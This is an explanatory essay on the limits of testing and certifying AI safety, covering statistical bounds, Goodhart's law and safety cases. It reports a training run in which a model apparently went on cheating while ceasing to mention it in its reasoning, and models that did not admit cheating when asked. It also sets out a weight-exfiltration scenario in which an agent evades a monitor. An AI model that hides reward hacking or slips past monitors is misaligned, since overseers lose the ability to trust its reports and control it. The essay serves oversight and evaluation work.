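A popular model that fails at one task in 100,000 would still fail 100 times a day if it performed 10 million tasks a day. That might be tolerable if each failure meant some lost files, but not if it meant a catastrophe. Suppose a model performs a billion tasks a year and the public would accept a 1% chance of a catastrophe per year. The failure rate would have to be below one in 100 billion. Demonstrating this directly would take 300 billion trials without a failure, which is as many tasks as users would give the model in 300 years.

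The bound also assumes that the trials are independent, but test runs are not. Testers might reach 300,000 runs by repeating 300 scenarios 1,000 times each. If the model always behaves the same way within a scenario, they have only 300 independent results, and the bound is one in 100 instead of one in 100,000. Copies of a model also share the same flaws, and agents that can communicate may influence one another, as the 1,200 agents at OpenAI did.

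Test runs also differ from typical use. Users bring files, tools and requests that testers didn't think of, and some search for a request that will get past the safeguards. Repeating the tests won't reveal a danger that arises only in situations they leave out. Tests can make a model look worse than it is, because many of them provoke bad behavior more strongly than ordinary work does. Models may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

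### When a measure becomes a target

Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" in which developers compete on safety, according to InternetUA. Competition could lead developers to train their models more carefully, but it could also lead them to improve their scores without improving the behaviour the scores are supposed to measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

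Google found a version of this problem in one of its own training runs. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to spot cheating. In this run, the training put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. It was a small run that did not produce a model for customers. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon:

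| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to cheating in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with cheating | Up 26% |
| Share of cheating that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer that counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the model was probably cheating more. If the 26% rise reflects the true amount of cheating, and the model cheated 1,000 times early in training, it would have mentioned 888 of those cases in its reasoning and left out 112. By the end it would have cheated 1,260 times, mentioning 801 cases, about a tenth fewer, and leaving out 459, about four times as many.

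In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden during training, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the model to stop mentioning it.

An auditor can do the same damage without being involved in training. If a certificate requires that fewer than 1% of a model's reasoning records mention cheating, the developer has an incentive to train the model not to mention it, which removes a useful warning sign. It is safer to keep some measures out of both training and certification and use them to check whether the official score is still meaningful. Gray Swan's private test items partly serve this purpose, but a developer can still overfit to the test by trying many versions of a model and releasing the one with the best score.

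### Why a model is easier to study than a field

Unlike a farmer, who can't grow the same crop again in the same weather with less fertiliser, a tester can give a model the same task 1,000 times and change one sentence. Kouremetis ran the same exercises under three sets of instructions, so the change in cheating could not be due to harder tasks or different models.

Developers can also save a copy of a model before its safety training and then test both versions. This would measure the effect of the safety work much more directly than a published rate, which reflects everything that went into the model. Carlson and colleagues had to search for uncertified plantations that resembled the certified ones, whereas the saved copy gives a developer an almost perfect comparison. Outsiders rarely get access to the earlier version, so an auditor would have to ask for it.

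Copies of a model would also allow the auditors to be re-checked. In Gujarat, engineers had to return to a factory within weeks, before conditions changed. If the developer keeps the exact version of a model, with its settings and tools, a second team can repeat a fifth of the reported tests a year later. Results would vary a little between runs, but the repeated tests would still reveal an auditor who consistently reported too little cheating.

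Developers can also test safeguards by experiment. A developer can plant 200 records of known misbehaviour among ordinary ones and count how many its monitor flags. This measures whether the safeguard works, not just whether it exists, and can be done before a real attack happens. Flagging 190 of the 200 would be good evidence that the monitor catches most attacks of the same kind, but not that it would catch an attack nobody had thought of.

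A model is harder to inspect than to copy because researchers can explain only part of what its weights do, even with full access to them. In AISI's tests, models did not always admit to cheating when asked, and analysing their written reasoning did not reveal every case. Even so, a developer can measure common failures far better than a biofuel producer can measure the emissions of a field. The main difficulty is measuring rare failures and behaviour in new situations.

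### Arguing for safety instead of measuring it

Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms faced a similar problem long before AI developers did, since nobody can run a reactor 300,000 times to test whether it melts down. Several countries require these operators to make a safety case, which is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For an AI agent, the main claim might be "this agent will not copy its own weights to an outside computer". Narrower claims together support the main one, and each has its own evidence and assumptions.

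Splitting a safety claim into steps makes it easier to show that a risk is very low. Suppose a theft of the weights can succeed only if the agent attempts it, a monitor misses the attempt and a limit on outgoing data fails. If testers find no failure in 150 trials of each step, the upper bound on each step's failure rate is about one in 50. Multiplying the three bounds gives one in 125,000 after 450 trials, whereas reaching that bound by testing all the steps together would take several hundred thousand.

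However, the multiplication is valid only if the steps fail independently. If the monitor is a copy of the same model, it may overlook exactly the attempts that the agent is inclined to make. In the worst case all three steps fail together, and the risk is one in 50. The testers examined each step separately, so the 450 trials can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

A safety case can also omit a critical hazard. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard behind the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown successfully for decades. Haddon-Cave also criticised the outside firm that was meant to give independent advice. An AI developer that wants to release a model has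 an even stronger motive to look for evidence that the model is safe, so a separate team should be paid to argue that it is not.

Judging such an argument also takes expertise, and experts can reasonably disagree. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that its risk was low but found the argument for it inadequate. No regulator has set a threshold for the level of risk or the strength of the evidence. Such an argument may also stop applying when the developer releases a more capable model or gives an old one new tools.

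Despite these weaknesses, a safety case has an advantage over a certificate that only lists procedures, because it states assumptions that later events can disprove. The assessment of loss-of-control risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate part on key assumptions. If a developer's safety case had assumed that agents in separate test environments could not communicate, the attack on Hugging Face would have been a reason to withdraw the safety case the same week, even if the developer's own agents had never misbehaved.
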